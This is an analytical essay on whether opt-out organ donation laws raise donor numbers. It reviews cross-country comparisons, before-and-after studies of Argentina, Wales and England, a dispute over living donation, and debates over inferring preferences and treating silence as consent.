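When someone dies without recording a decision, relatives usually decide, so a new default can add donors only if it changes what relatives decide or what hospitals do. Most comparisons between countries find more donors under opt-out. Studies of countries that changed their law better test the law's effect, but their results conflict, sometimes for the same country.

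### Donor rates in opt-in and opt-out countries

Johnson and Goldstein, who compared the European registers in 2003, also compared the number of deceased donors in 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001. Using a regression that controlled for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, they estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, an increase of 16.3% (p < 0.02). That is a difference of only 2.3 donors per million people, although even the closest opt-in and opt-out registers differed by nearly sixty percentage points.

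Gimbel and colleagues found a much larger difference, 10.8 against 16.9 donors per million people, across 28 European countries. Johnson and Goldstein thought this might be because many of those countries had very low donor rates. Steffel and colleagues point out in their review that Gimbel's team also did not control for mortality, national income or health spending, and classified countries by hospital practice rather than by law. Doctors who act on presumed consent may also be more supportive of transplantation in general, which could account for part of the difference.

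Abadie and Gay (2006) used more controls, including health spending, causes of death, religion and legal tradition. They estimated that donation rates across 22 countries and ten years were 16 to 32% higher under opt-out, depending on the statistical model. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O’Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) covered 48 countries from 2000 to 2012. Steffel and colleagues give its estimate as 43%.

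Other researchers found no clear difference. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, in which Arshad and colleagues found no significant difference in deceased donation and significantly fewer living donors under opt-out. But a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be as large as one that is. Healy, who studied 17 countries, estimated 2.7 more donors per million people under opt-out. This was slightly more than Johnson and Goldstein estimated, but Healy could not rule out chance.

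International rankings are weaker evidence for opt-out than they may seem. According to McLaughlin and Mays, eight of the ten countries with the highest rates of deceased donation in 2022 had opt-out. But 19 of the 27 members of the European Union have it too, so we would expect about seven of any ten EU countries to have it even if the law made no difference. McLaughlin and Mays also mention Iceland, which rose from the middle or lower part of the rankings to near the top within a few years of adopting opt-out. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, so one extra donor raises its rate by more than 2.5 per million people.

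### Spain, Catholic countries and common law

Spain has the highest donor rate in the world and has had an opt-out law since 1979, so it raises the opt-out average in any comparison that includes it. But Dallacker and colleagues point out that its donor rate did not begin to rise until ten years after the law. Researchers usually credit the rise to a national network of transplant coordinators and education programmes. This fits what Lehmann told the Bundestag about Spanish hospitals. The law may have made the coordinators' work easier, but it wasn't enough without them.

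A single country can change an average considerably. Suppose a study includes ten opt-out countries, and one of them has 20 more donors per million population (pmp) than the others because its hospitals are better organised. That country alone raises the opt-out average by 2 pmp, almost as much as the whole difference Johnson and Goldstein found. Controls for infrastructure should remove some of this effect, but they rely on rough proxies and do not measure how well a hospital recognises possible donors or talks to families.

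Spain is not the only opt-out country with a high donor rate. In *Does Implementing Opt-Out Solve The Organ Shortage Problem?*, Schulze Spuentrup (2023) reports that the countries with the highest donor rates in 2019 all had opt-out laws, except the United States. Her figures cover only donation after brain death, which lowers the ranking of countries such as England and the Netherlands, where many donations take place after the donor's heart has stopped.

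Religion and legal tradition are harder to separate from the default. Felder and Abbasi compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries had a Catholic majority, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries. All five common-law countries, including the United States and Australia, had opt-in. After allowing for religion and health spending, Felder and Abbasi estimate that opt-out countries carried out about nine more deceased-donor transplants per million people each year, or roughly three more donors if each provides three organs. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 18 transplants. Catholic countries had about eleven more transplants per million people than other countries with the same default.

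Felder and Abbasi acknowledge that religion may influence which law a country chooses. If Catholic voters or politicians are more willing to accept opt-out, and Catholic families are also more willing to donate, then opt-out countries would have more donors even if the law had no effect. Controlling for Catholic majorities helps, but it puts Spain and Austria in the same category and cannot account for everything associated with religion.

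Shepherd and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of consent laws by using an instrumental variable, which must influence which law a country has but not affect donation in any other way. According to Felder and Abbasi, the team chose measures of civic engagement, such as volunteering and giving to charity. These measures probably don't meet the second condition, because people who volunteer and give money may also be more willing to donate organs.

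### Before and after a change of law

Religion and legal tradition change slowly, so comparing a country with itself before and after a new law removes much of their influence. But donor rates also change over time for other reasons. Steffel and colleagues describe an Austrian transplant centre that had 119% more donors in 1982–85, after the country adopted opt-out, than in 1965–81. The earlier period includes the first years of transplant surgery, when there would have been few donors under any law. In Chile, the donation rate was 29% lower in the two years after the 2010 switch to opt-out than in the previous decade, and families refused more often. Two years is too short a period to establish a lasting effect.

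Dallacker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the law from long-term trends. They identified 39 countries with presumed consent, but only five had both enough data from before and after the switch and a change in the law that also changed practice: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Their model allowed each country its own starting rate and steady yearly change. It estimated a single effect of opt-out across all five countries, and a single effect of the pandemic for 2020 to 2022.

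The odds of donation rose by an average of 2.69% a year, regardless of the law. Because so few people become donors in any year, the odds are practically the same as the donor rate. At that pace, the average donor rate in one decade is about 30% higher than in the decade before, so a simple before-and-after comparison could find a large increase that the law did not cause.

After adjusting for the trend, Dallacker and colleagues found that opt-out was associated with a 1.67% fall in the odds of donation. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under the model, runs from a fall of about 6.6% to a rise of 3.5%. In a country with 15 donors per million people, a 3.5% rise would add only about half a donor per million. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. The data were about 160 times as probable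 under a model with no policy effect as under a model with one.

The Bayes factor of 160 overstates the evidence against a small effect, because it depends on which effects the alternative model treats as plausible, and that model allowed for enormous effects. Data can be strong evidence against a doubling of the donor rate but little evidence for or against a rise of 5%. However, Dallacker and colleagues varied the range of effects from half to twice the original width and reached the same conclusion each time.

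The credible interval is probably also too narrow. The study's binomial model assumes that each person's chance of becoming a donor is independent of everyone else's, which limits how much donor numbers should vary from year to year. Real donor numbers also change after a scandal, a campaign or a hospital reorganisation. The study is good evidence against a large sudden increase across these five countries, but it can't rule out a gain of one donor pmp as firmly as the interval suggests.

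Schulze Spuentrup used another method, called synthetic control, to study two countries that switched to opt-out, Argentina and Wales. The method compares each with a weighted average of countries that kept opt-in, with weights chosen so that the average resembles the switching country before the change. Her synthetic Argentina was 54% Scotland, 27% Germany, 16% Northern Ireland and 4% Ireland. Her synthetic Wales was 39% Germany and 36% Romania, with smaller shares for the United States and Scotland.

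After the switch, Argentina averaged 13.87 donors per million people, 40% more than its synthetic counterpart's 9.91. Wales averaged 15.63, 34% more than its counterpart's 11.64. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't have affected them. The peer-reviewed version, *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* (2025), also concludes that both countries achieved substantially higher rates than they would have without the reform.

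To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, Schulze Spuentrup treated each opt-in country as if it had also switched and calculated its gap in the same way. Wales diverged from its synthetic counterpart more than any of the twelve other countries, relative to how closely each pair had matched before. In its own comparison, Argentina came second to the Netherlands, which did not change its law in that period. If the law had no effect, a country would come first of thirteen about 8% of the time and first or second about 15% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

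The choice of comparison countries also matters, but Germany's falling transplant rate cannot explain most of the difference. Germany makes up a large part of both synthetic countries, and Felder and Abbasi found that its rate fell more steeply than any other in their sample. That fall would make Argentina and Wales look better by comparison, whatever caused it. When Schulze Spuentrup removed Germany, however, the gap for Argentina shrank only somewhat and the result for Wales stayed similar.

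### The dispute over living donors

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, by Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, compares six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in the switching country. If the rate rose by 3 donors per million people in Wales and by 2 per million in comparable opt-in countries, the estimated effect would be 1 donor per million. The paper also examines living donors, whom an opt-out law does not cover.

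The estimates below show the average yearly change in donors pmp after the switch. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Country and year of the switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina, 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales, 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England, 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands, 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
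| Scotland, 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | +1.21 | −4.59* |

On average, deceased donation rose by 7%, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12 donors per million population (pmp). Living donation fell by 29% (p = 0.026). The averages give each country equal weight, so Wales counts as much as England, which has almost twenty times as many people. Weighting by population would reduce the gain in deceased donors to about 0.7 pmp, because the large rise in Argentina and the fall in England would mostly cancel out.

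Güntürkün and colleagues think opt-out makes people less willing to give a kidney while alive because they believe it has solved the shortage. In one of their experiments, 1,721 people in Germany and Austria imagined living under opt-in or opt-out, in a country where either 15% or 85% of people were registered. When 85% were registered, participants were less willing under opt-out to donate to friends, distant relatives and strangers. The differences were only about a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the default made no detectable difference to their willingness to donate to close family.

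This explanation seems too weak to account for a fall of 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues note that altruistic donations made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20, and 7% in the United States in 2021. If these figures leave out donations to friends and distant relatives, the law might discourage a larger group of donors. But almost all donations from that group would still have to stop to produce a 29% fall if donations between close relatives stayed the same.

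The University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* summarises an objection by the economist Stefan Felder. Felder argues that the apparent fall in living donation under opt-out laws depends on the comparison countries, especially Turkey and Cyprus, where living donation rates have been extremely volatile. Difference-in-differences works only if the switching and comparison countries would have followed parallel trends without the reform. If living donation rose in Turkey for unrelated reasons, the method could show a fall in the countries that switched even if the reform had no effect.

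Felder also objects to the assumption by Güntürkün and colleagues that the reform could affect donation up to three years before it took effect, which they made because governments announce such laws in advance. According to the University of Basel, without this assumption the fall in living donation disappears entirely and the effect on deceased donation becomes positive and statistically significant. Felder attributes the decline after 2020 to the pandemic. Living donation was an obvious thing to interrupt, because hospitals can postpone operations on healthy donors. The estimate for England amounts to roughly 430 fewer living donors a year, and it is hard to believe that a law about deceased donation caused such a large drop by itself during the pandemic.

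However, removing the anticipation period may create a different error. This method normally compares later years with the last year before the reform could have had any effect. Güntürkün and colleagues count 2021 as the first full year of opt-out in England, Scotland and the Netherlands. The comparison year is therefore 2017 with three years of anticipation, but 2020 without it, when the pandemic had already disrupted donation. Later increases in donation could then look like an effect of the law when they were partly a recovery from the pandemic. If Felder changed only this assumption, his positive result for deceased donors is not much more reliable than the negative result for living donors.

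Güntürkün and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Felder, but their original article includes a check that leaves out 2020 to 2023, and they report that the results kept the same direction. Leaving out those years removes all the opt-out data for England, Scotland and the Netherlands, so the check depends on Argentina, Slovakia and Wales. None of these had a statistically significant fall in living donation in the main analysis.

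Felder does not deny that living donation can fall. His own study with Abbasi models a person deciding whether to give a kidney to a relative. Let *u* be what the patient gains from a transplant, α how much the possible donor cares about that gain (from 0 to 1), *l* what the donor loses by donating, and *p* the patient's chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor. The person donates if α*u* − *l* is at least *p*α*u*. If α*u* is 10 and *l* is 4, she donates if *p* is at most 0.6. If *p* rises to 0.7, she would rather wait, even though she cares about the patient just as much.

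Felder and Abbasi estimated how the supply of kidneys from deceased donors affects living donation. They used deaths from accidents, violence and other external causes in 22 countries, which change that supply for reasons unrelated to living donors. Each additional kidney from a deceased donor reduced living donation by an estimated 0.36 kidneys. Doctors may also contribute to this reduction. Felder and Abbasi cite a Spanish survey in which 83.4% of patients on the waiting list had not been told that living donation was an option.

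In this model, living donation falls only if the law first increases the supply from deceased donors, and it falls by less than that supply rises. The 1.21 extra deceased donors in Güntürkün and colleagues' study would provide about two kidneys, which should reduce living donation by about 0.7 pmp, much less than the 4.59 pmp drop in the study. So a small loss of living donors is plausible wherever opt-out raises deceased donation, but the large loss in that study probably has some other cause.

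Felder and Abbasi predict that Switzerland will gain 6.9 kidneys per million people from deceased donors and lose 2.5 from living donors, for a net gain of about 39 kidneys a year. The loss follows from their estimate of 0.36, but the gain comes from comparing opt-in with opt-out countries, which also differ in religion and hospitals. Only one country in their sample changed its law during the study period, and that was during the pandemic.

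### Why researchers disagree about Argentina and Wales

Schulze Spuentrup estimates that opt-out added about 4 deceased donors per million people in both Argentina and Wales, and Güntürkün and colleagues put the gain at about 5. Dallacker and colleagues found no gain across five countries, including Argentina and Wales. These findings differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about what would have happened without the reform.

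Argentina's donor rate was already rising a few years before the law took effect in December 2005. Dallacker and colleagues assume that this rise would have continued without the law, so their model attributes most of the later growth to Argentina's existing trend. The other two studies assume that Argentina would have developed like the opt-in countries they compared it with, so they attribute the extra growth to the law. Dallacker and colleagues' estimate is more accurate if Argentine hospitals were steadily improving anyway. But if the law caused a gradual rise, their model may have attributed some of it to the existing trend. They found strong evidence that donation didn't grow faster after the switch, but this test also assumed that the change was the same in all five countries.

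Schulze Spuentrup suggests that public debate before the law made the Argentine increase start early. That is possible, but we would also expect an early start if something other than the law caused the increase. She notes another sharp increase after 2016, when a twelve-year-old girl who needed a heart campaigned for organ donation and died without receiving one. Argentina then passed a law, named Justina after her, that weakened the relatives' veto. The later increase may be due to the publicity or to the weaker veto, and neither is an effect of the default adopted in 2005.

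The choice of countries also affects the result. Schulze Spuentrup left out Chile because it had also introduced a rule giving registered donors priority if they need an organ themselves, so the effect of opt-out could not be isolated. Dallacker and colleagues included it. In their model, countries with more donors have more influence on the common effect, and Argentina has more inhabitants than the other four countries together, so a real increase in Wales would barely change their result.

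Wales is the better case for opt-out, since both studies that compare it with opt-in countries find a clear rise. But Wales has only about three million people, so a gain of four donors per million means about twelve more donors a year. The law also came with a publicity campaign, which could also explain the rise. Schulze Spuentrup replies that other countries ran campaigns without a similar increase. If the law worked by persuading relatives, their consent rate should have risen, but the Welsh evidence on that is mixed.

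England's results are the hardest to interpret because the law took effect in the first months of the pandemic. Dallacker and colleagues estimate that the pandemic reduced the odds of donation by about 20% in the countries they studied, with a slow recovery up to 2022. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* compares consent before and after the reforms in England and the Netherlands, leaving out 2020 and 2021. This avoids the worst years, but the comparison can't show what English families would have said in 2023 if the law had not changed.

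### How a gap of 65 points can become one donor

An example shows why a new default can greatly change a register but hardly change the number of donors. Suppose that in each million people, 40 a year die in circumstances that allow donation, which is close to the rate of family conversations in England. Twelve of them had registered as donors, 2 had recorded a refusal and 26 had recorded nothing. The effective consent rate is 30% under opt-in (12 of 40) and 95% under opt-out (38 of 40).

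Suppose that families agree to donation in 90% of cases where the person had registered. Where the person had recorded nothing, they agree in 45% of cases under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, because a few relatives take the new default as a hint. In both systems, 80% of the people whose families agree become donors.

| Per million people each year | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as consenting | 12 | 38 |
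| Registered, and the family agrees | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Nothing recorded, and the family agrees | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Become donors | 18.0 | 19.0 |

The consent rate is 65 percentage points higher under opt-out, but this adds one donor per million people (pmp), a gain of about 6%. If hospitals followed the default without asking anyone, there would be 9.6 donors pmp under opt-in and 30.4 under opt-out. Nearly all of this difference disappears because families agree to many donations under opt-in and refuse many under opt-out. Dallacker and colleagues cite a scenario analysis by Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado, which found that switching to opt-out would by itself increase organ recovery by 0 to 5% where doctors follow families' preferences.

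The result is sensitive to how relatives respond. Agreement in the silent cases would have to rise by 11 percentage points, instead of 5, to produce the gain of 2.3 donors pmp that Johnson and Goldstein estimated. If the new law makes registration seem unnecessary, and only 10 of the 40 have registered instead of 12, the number of donors under opt-out falls to 18.4 and more than half of the gain is lost.

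A gain of one donor per million people would still mean almost 60 more donors a year in a country the size of England, and perhaps 170 more transplants. But Güntürkün and colleagues' estimate has a margin of error of about two donors per million either way, which is too wide to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

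## Inferring a preference from choices that follow the default

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If tea and coffee cost the same and someone buys tea, she presumably prefers tea. This reasoning fails for a person who would be a donor under opt-out and a non-donor under opt-in, because her two choices imply opposite preferences. It may still work for people who would make the same choice under both rules.

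### What a person's status reveals when declaring is a burden

*The impact of presumed consent legislation on cadaveric organ donation* (Abadie and Gay, 2006) offers the simplest account of people who would keep either default. In its model, people record a wish only if what they gain or lose from being a donor (*v*) outweighs the burden of recording it (*c*). If someone would keep either default, we learn only that her *v* lies between −*c* and *c*.

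Someone who would keep either default has a preference weaker than *c*, the burden of changing her status. This tells us a lot if *c* is small. If registering takes ten minutes and bothers nobody, she cares less about whether she is a donor than about ten minutes of her time, so giving her the wrong status does her little harm by her own standards. But *c* also includes the discomfort of thinking about one's own death. If that discomfort is severe, a person could dread donation and still never object. We can't tell from register totals how large *c* is, so we can't use them to show that people who stay silent hardly mind.

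The burden of departing from the default could also differ between the two rules. Telling the state that you refuse to help strangers may be more embarrassing than telling it that you are willing. If objecting is harder than signing up, some fairly determined opponents will remain donors under opt-out, while the only supporters who fail to sign up under opt-in will be those mildly in favour.

Felder and Abbasi use the model to predict that opt-out increases actual donations, assuming families generally don't override the default. But families in England refuse donation in about half of deemed-consent cases, so the model explains register entries better than it predicts donations.

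### Consistent choosers

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, working paper 2018, journal article 2020) develops a method that does not require knowing anyone's *v* or *c*. Goldin and Reck call a person consistent if she would make the same choice under either default, and they treat only consistent choices as evidence of a preference. However, researchers usually see each person under only one default. A donor on an opt-out register might have signed up anyway, or might simply have done nothing.

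Researchers can instead infer preferences from people who go against the default. Suppose nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Then everyone who signs up under opt-in would also be a donor under opt-out, and everyone who objects under opt-out would also be a non-donor under opt-in. Let *A* be the share of the population who are donors under opt-in and *B* the share under opt-out. Consistent supporters of donation make up *A* of the population and consistent opponents make up 1 − *B*, so the share of these two groups who favour donation is *A* / (*A* + 1 − *B*). The remaining *B* − *A* of the population follow the default.

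In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment with the imaginary state, 42% agreed to donate under opt-in and 82% under opt-out, where the other 18% declined. So 60% of participants would make the same choice under either default (42 + 18), and 70% of those favoured donation (42 out of 60). The other 40% followed the default. The share of the whole group who wanted to donate could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the default followers did, to 82%, if all of them did. The two percentages alone cannot narrow that range. They come from only about 115 people, so the 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

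The same calculation gives very different results with other data from earlier sections.

| Data | Yes under opt-in | Yes under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent choosers in favour | Possible range for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein's experiment | 42% | 82% | 60% | 70% | 42–82% |
| Moseley and Stoker's British survey | 15% | 23% | 92% | 16% | 15–23% |
| European registers in 2003, averages | 15% | 98% | 18% | 86% | 15–98% |
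| Dutch register, 2020 and 2026 | 27% | 69% | 58% | 47% | 27–69% |

The range is narrow when few people follow the default, as in the British survey, but it can still describe something other than the preference being inferred. A yes in that survey meant only a visit to the register's website.

For the European registers, the range of 15% to 98% is almost useless, since hardly anyone would have guessed that support lay outside it. The 86% isn't trustworthy either. Goldin and Reck require the people under each default to be alike, as they would be if defaults were assigned at random, but these countries' defaults were not. Pairing Denmark with Sweden puts support among consistent choosers at 23%, while pairing Germany with Austria puts it at 99.8%. Real opinion could hardly differ that much between two pairs of neighbours.

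The Dutch figures at least come from one country, but the 2020 law came with a letter to every adult. The 27% who had said yes by January 2020 had not received that letter, and some of the others would probably have said yes if they had received one under opt-in. By 2026 the share of recorded yeses had reached 34%, although people no longer had to say yes to be donors. Using 34% instead of 27% for *A* raises support among consistent choosers from a minority (47%) to a majority (52%).

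### How the assumptions can fail for organ donation

The calculation assumes that no one chooses against the default because it is the default, but some people probably do. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. An example is someone who would register as a donor under opt-in but objects under opt-out because he resents the presumption of consent. The Dutch donors who switched to non-donor when their country adopted presumed consent may have been frame-defiers, though publicity about the law could have changed some people's minds about donation itself.

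Suppose 10% of the participants in the imaginary state were frame-defiers, who choose against whichever default they are given. They would be among the 42% who said yes under opt-in and also among the 18% who said no under opt-out. Only 32% of participants would then be consistent supporters and 8% consistent opponents, so support among consistent choosers would be 80%, not 70%. Frame-defiers add equally to both groups, which pulls the estimate towards an even split. If we don't know how many there are, we can conclude only that at least 70% of consistent choosers favour donation. The lower limit on support in the whole population drops from 42% to 24% (42 minus 18), and the upper limit is 100%.

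Goldin and Reck also assume that the default does not affect which outcome a person prefers. A tedious form doesn't violate this assumption, because it makes one answer harder to give without making the outcome better or worse. But the ratings collected by Davidai and colleagues suggest that donating seems like a great sacrifice under opt-in and an ordinary courtesy under opt-out. If so, a person who donates only under opt-out may have two reasonable preferences about two different acts, much like someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer because the weather changes how much she enjoys each. There would then be no single preference to recover from the donor's choices.

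A similar problem arises if people take the default as advice, because an opt-out law may then change which outcome they prefer. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely in their main application, a company pension plan that switched to automatic enrolment. They reason that if employees had taken the new default rate as advice, those who had joined before the switch would have moved their contributions to it, but they did not. People know less about transplantation than about their own pay, so this finding doesn't easily extend to organ donation.

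The method removes the effect of the default but leaves every other influence in place, so a choice that stays the same under both rules can still be mistaken. A man who wrongly believes that doctors try less hard to save registered donors would refuse under both rules and would be recorded as preferring not to donate. In an experiment with hypothetical choices, someone who wants to appear generous may say yes under both rules because her answer commits her to nothing.

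### What people who follow the default might want

Support for donation in the imaginary state would be 70% overall if inconsistent choosers wanted the same as consistent ones, but the pension study gives reason to doubt that they do. In that study, 49% of new employees enrolled under opt-in and 86% under opt-out, so 63% were consistent, and 78% of those wanted to enrol. But employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and also much more likely to want the pension. This means that the employees who followed the default were disproportionately people with less reason to join.

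Goldin and Reck allowed for this in two ways, using the same employees and enrolment records each time. When they assumed that employees of the same pay, age, sex and race wanted the pension equally often whether or not they were consistent, they estimated that 71% of inconsistent employees wanted it. When they assumed instead that people follow the default if they have little at stake, the estimate fell to 56%.

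This second approach is essentially Abadie and Gay's model with a particular shape for the distribution of *v*. If *v* follows a bell curve and *c* is the same for everyone, then about 55% of inconsistent participants in the imaginary state experiment, and 64% of all participants, favoured donation. But the bell curve is a guess. If nearly everyone with *v* between −*c* and *c* were slightly squeamish, the experiment would have produced the same two percentages, even though fewer than half of the participants favoured donation.

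Matching people by age or background might help with donor registers, because young Dutch adults are much less likely than older ones to have recorded a choice. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger adults. Among the older adults, 60% are consistent, and 80% of those favour donation. Among the younger adults, 30% are consistent, and 50% of those favour it. Overall, 70% of consistent choosers would then favour donation, but only 61% of inconsistent choosers would, because more of them are young. Matching still assumes that a twenty-year-old who ignores the government's letter wants the same as one who answers it, and their different reactions to the letter are a reason to doubt that.

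Asking people to choose without a default doesn't settle what inconsistent choosers want, because two experiments that did so lead to opposite conclusions. If the 79% who agreed to donate without a default in the imaginary state showed what everyone wanted, about 93% of the inconsistent participants would have favoured donation (37 of the 40 points between 42% and 82%). But in Kessler and Roth's laboratory, the yes/no question produced no more donors than opt-in. By the same reasoning, practically none of the people in Massachusetts who would follow the default want to donate.

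Researchers could learn more by making people less susceptible to the default without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure or simplifying the process. Suppose a shorter form raised sign-ups under opt-in from 42% to 50% and objections under opt-out from 18% to 20%. Another 10% of people would then choose the same way under either default, and eight in ten of them would favour donation. This would be evidence about the preferences of people who had followed the default only because the longer form put them off.

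A suitable change is harder to find for people who follow the default because they have never thought about donation. Giving them more time may create a preference instead of removing an obstacle to expressing one they already had. The list of organs that Kessler and Roth showed some participants has the same drawback, since it may have given them a new reason to donate.

Perhaps many inconsistent choosers have no preference at all. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this view and say that anyone who holds it should limit the analysis to the consistent choosers. Saying that between 42% and 82% of participants in the experiment favoured donation implies that the inconsistent choosers also had preferences, which the researchers failed to detect. If the inconsistent choosers had none, then 42% of participants were in favour, 18% were against and 40% had no view. This seems a better description of people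 like the undecided Virginians, though some inconsistent choosers surely do have a preference and have just never posted the form.

### Choices that hold under every default

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel judge how well off people are directly by what they choose, without searching for hidden preferences. Roughly, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. They accept that this method gives no answer where her choices conflict.

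By this standard, donating is better for the 42% who would choose it under either default, and not donating is better for the 18% who would refuse under either. For the remaining 40%, neither outcome is better. Switching from opt-in to opt-out changes the status of only these people, so we can't use this standard to determine whether the switch gives them what they want. Opt-out does have a modest advantage in reducing the paperwork and discomfort of declaring a choice, because only 18% of people have to act under it, compared with 42% under opt-in.

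Goldin and Reck object that the criterion is least informative about the group that matters most for the choice of default, and that it requires knowing what each person would choose under both rules, when researchers usually observe choices under only one. Both objections are fair, but if the 40% really have no preference, it is also an advantage that the criterion doesn't assign them one. The more ambitious estimates would still produce a percentage for them.

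Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to reduce the ambiguity by disregarding choices that people made while confused or manipulated. For instance, one could argue that a person's failure to object should not count if she did not know about the opt-out law. But if researchers discard only that choice, her failure to sign up under opt-in remains, and she looks like a clear opponent of donation. She may have known just as little about how to sign up. Unless researchers apply the same test to both choices, they can get either answer by choosing which one to discard.

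Inferring a preference from these choices also requires deciding what belongs to the default and what belongs to the option itself. Bernheim and Rangel propose asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever chooses it, so it belongs to the option, whereas the salience of a default is a condition of choosing and does not. Removing a kidney after death is also the same operation whoever authorised it. But the young woman who planned to opt in, so that the donation would clearly be her choice, wanted to make the decision herself, which nobody else could do for her.

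If a person values making the choice herself, then her signing up under opt-in does not show that she would want the state to presume her consent. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to leave conditions such as who makes the choice out of the description of the options, because otherwise a person's own choices could never guide anyone who decides for her. They accept that other researchers may include them. Leaving out the act of choosing loses nothing for people who care only about what happens to their organs, but for her it omits the main thing she values.

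### Choosing a default for the people it affects

A government has to set some default even if it can't find out what everyone wants. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, argues that it should look at the preferences of people who would follow whichever default it sets, since the rule doesn't change the outcome for anyone else. The default that most of the whole population prefers can therefore be the wrong one.

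If three quarters of the 40% who follow the default in the imaginary state would rather not donate, donation would still have majority support (42% plus 10%, or 52%). But opt-out would give donor status to 30% of the population who don't want it in order to give it to 10% who do. If feelings are equally strong on both sides, opt-in serves the people who follow the default better, despite the majority support for donation.

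Counting how many people leave each default doesn't reveal the preferences of those who follow the default, because they never leave it. In this example, 42% leave the default under opt-in and 18% under opt-out, which seems to favour opt-out, but these figures depend only on the consistent choosers. Goldin finds that existing methods for choosing a default share this fault, because none takes account of the preferences of people whose choices follow the default. He proposes, among other things, estimating those preferences from the choices of demographically similar people. The pension study later did this and got the spread of answers described above.

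Goldin treats organ donation as an exception. He thinks donors benefit other people so much that there are grounds for opt-out apart from what the affected people prefer. He calls the right direction relatively uncontroversial, though many legislators in the German debate dispute it. His argument also depends on opt-out increasing transplants, and estimates of the effect range from nothing to several donors per million people. He adds that a government may still have to weigh the preferences of the people affected when they conflict with its goal. A minister who defends opt-out on the grounds that it may save lives doesn't need to know what silent people want, but she then can't cite the 82%, or a register that is 98% full, as evidence that they agreed.

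## Whether silence is consent, and whether consent is moral approval

A minister might argue that not objecting under an opt-out law is a way of consenting, so she doesn't need to show that silent people want to donate. Whether she is right depends on what consent is. If consent is a state of mind, such as willingness, a government can only guess at it from someone's silence. If consent is something a person does, staying silent might sometimes be a way of doing it, just as raising a hand can be.

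### When silence can be consent

The American bioethicist Robert Veatch thought talk of presumed consent was dishonest. He criticised it with Jonathan Pitt in *The Myth of Presumed Consent* (1995) and again in later work. He argued that presuming consent means claiming that people would agree if asked, which he thought would be false at least 25% of the time. He added that most European opt-out laws don't make this claim and simply allow doctors to take organs from people who did not object, which he called routine salvaging. He thought anyone who favours this should defend it openly as a way to get more organs. The US National Academies' *Organ Donation* (2006) also criticises people for confusing presumed consent with routine removal, or conflating the two on purpose.

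The Dutch philosopher den Hartogh also rejects presumed consent in *In the best interests of the deceased* (2011), because it wrongly treats consent as a state of mind. But in *Tacitly consenting to donate one’s organs* (2011), he argues that silence can be genuine consent if the person is fully informed about what it means and objecting is almost no burden.

The political philosopher Ben Saunders argues in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (2012) that consent is an act, and that people can perform it by saying nothing. His example is a meeting whose chair declares a motion carried unless someone objects. Members who keep quiet have agreed to let it pass, and the chair doesn't have to guess what they think.

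Saunders (2010) had been more doubtful two years earlier. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, he used the same meeting to show what may be missing in organ donation. People may not know that their silence counts, or what it commits them to. Objecting may bring disapproval, and even deciding means thinking about one's own death. He wrote that he knew of no one who concluded that a person had actually consented simply by not opting out.

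MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, argues that clear announcements are not enough for silence to count as consent, because a person must also understand that she is authorising something. He imagines Peter, a 45-year-old Austrian who saw some government advertisements about the opt-out rule but paid little attention. An accident leaves Peter brain-dead, and doctors take his organs. He has no close family. Such ignorance is common, since only 19% of Austrians in a European survey MacKay cites knew their country's rules on donation. Saunders had answered a similar worry by saying that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that this principle protects Peter's doctors from a charge of wrongdoing but doesn't show that Peter consented. That seems right, because a member who sleeps through a meeting hasn't agreed to the motions passed there.

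A meeting also differs from a register in having a deadline. Members must object during the meeting, so a member who knows the rule and stays quiet has made a decision. A donor register stays open for life. A woman who knows the rule and means to object next month has not consented this month, but if she dies before then, her record will look the same as a willing neighbour's. Den Hartogh discusses a related objection, that opt-out is slightly manipulative because it exploits a common weakness in how people make decisions. The Dutch procedure comes closer to a meeting than most, because the authorities send a letter and a reminder before they record "no objection".

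Silent people may also not know which organs their silence covers. *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* (Williams and Manson, 2022) describes the old English opt-in form, which asked people whether they wanted to donate all or some of their organs and tissue. Under opt-out, a silent person never has to answer that question. Williams and Manson imagine a country where 85% of citizens are willing to donate in general, but only 35% would donate their corneas. A government there could hardly presume consent to cornea donation because 85% are willing to donate in general.

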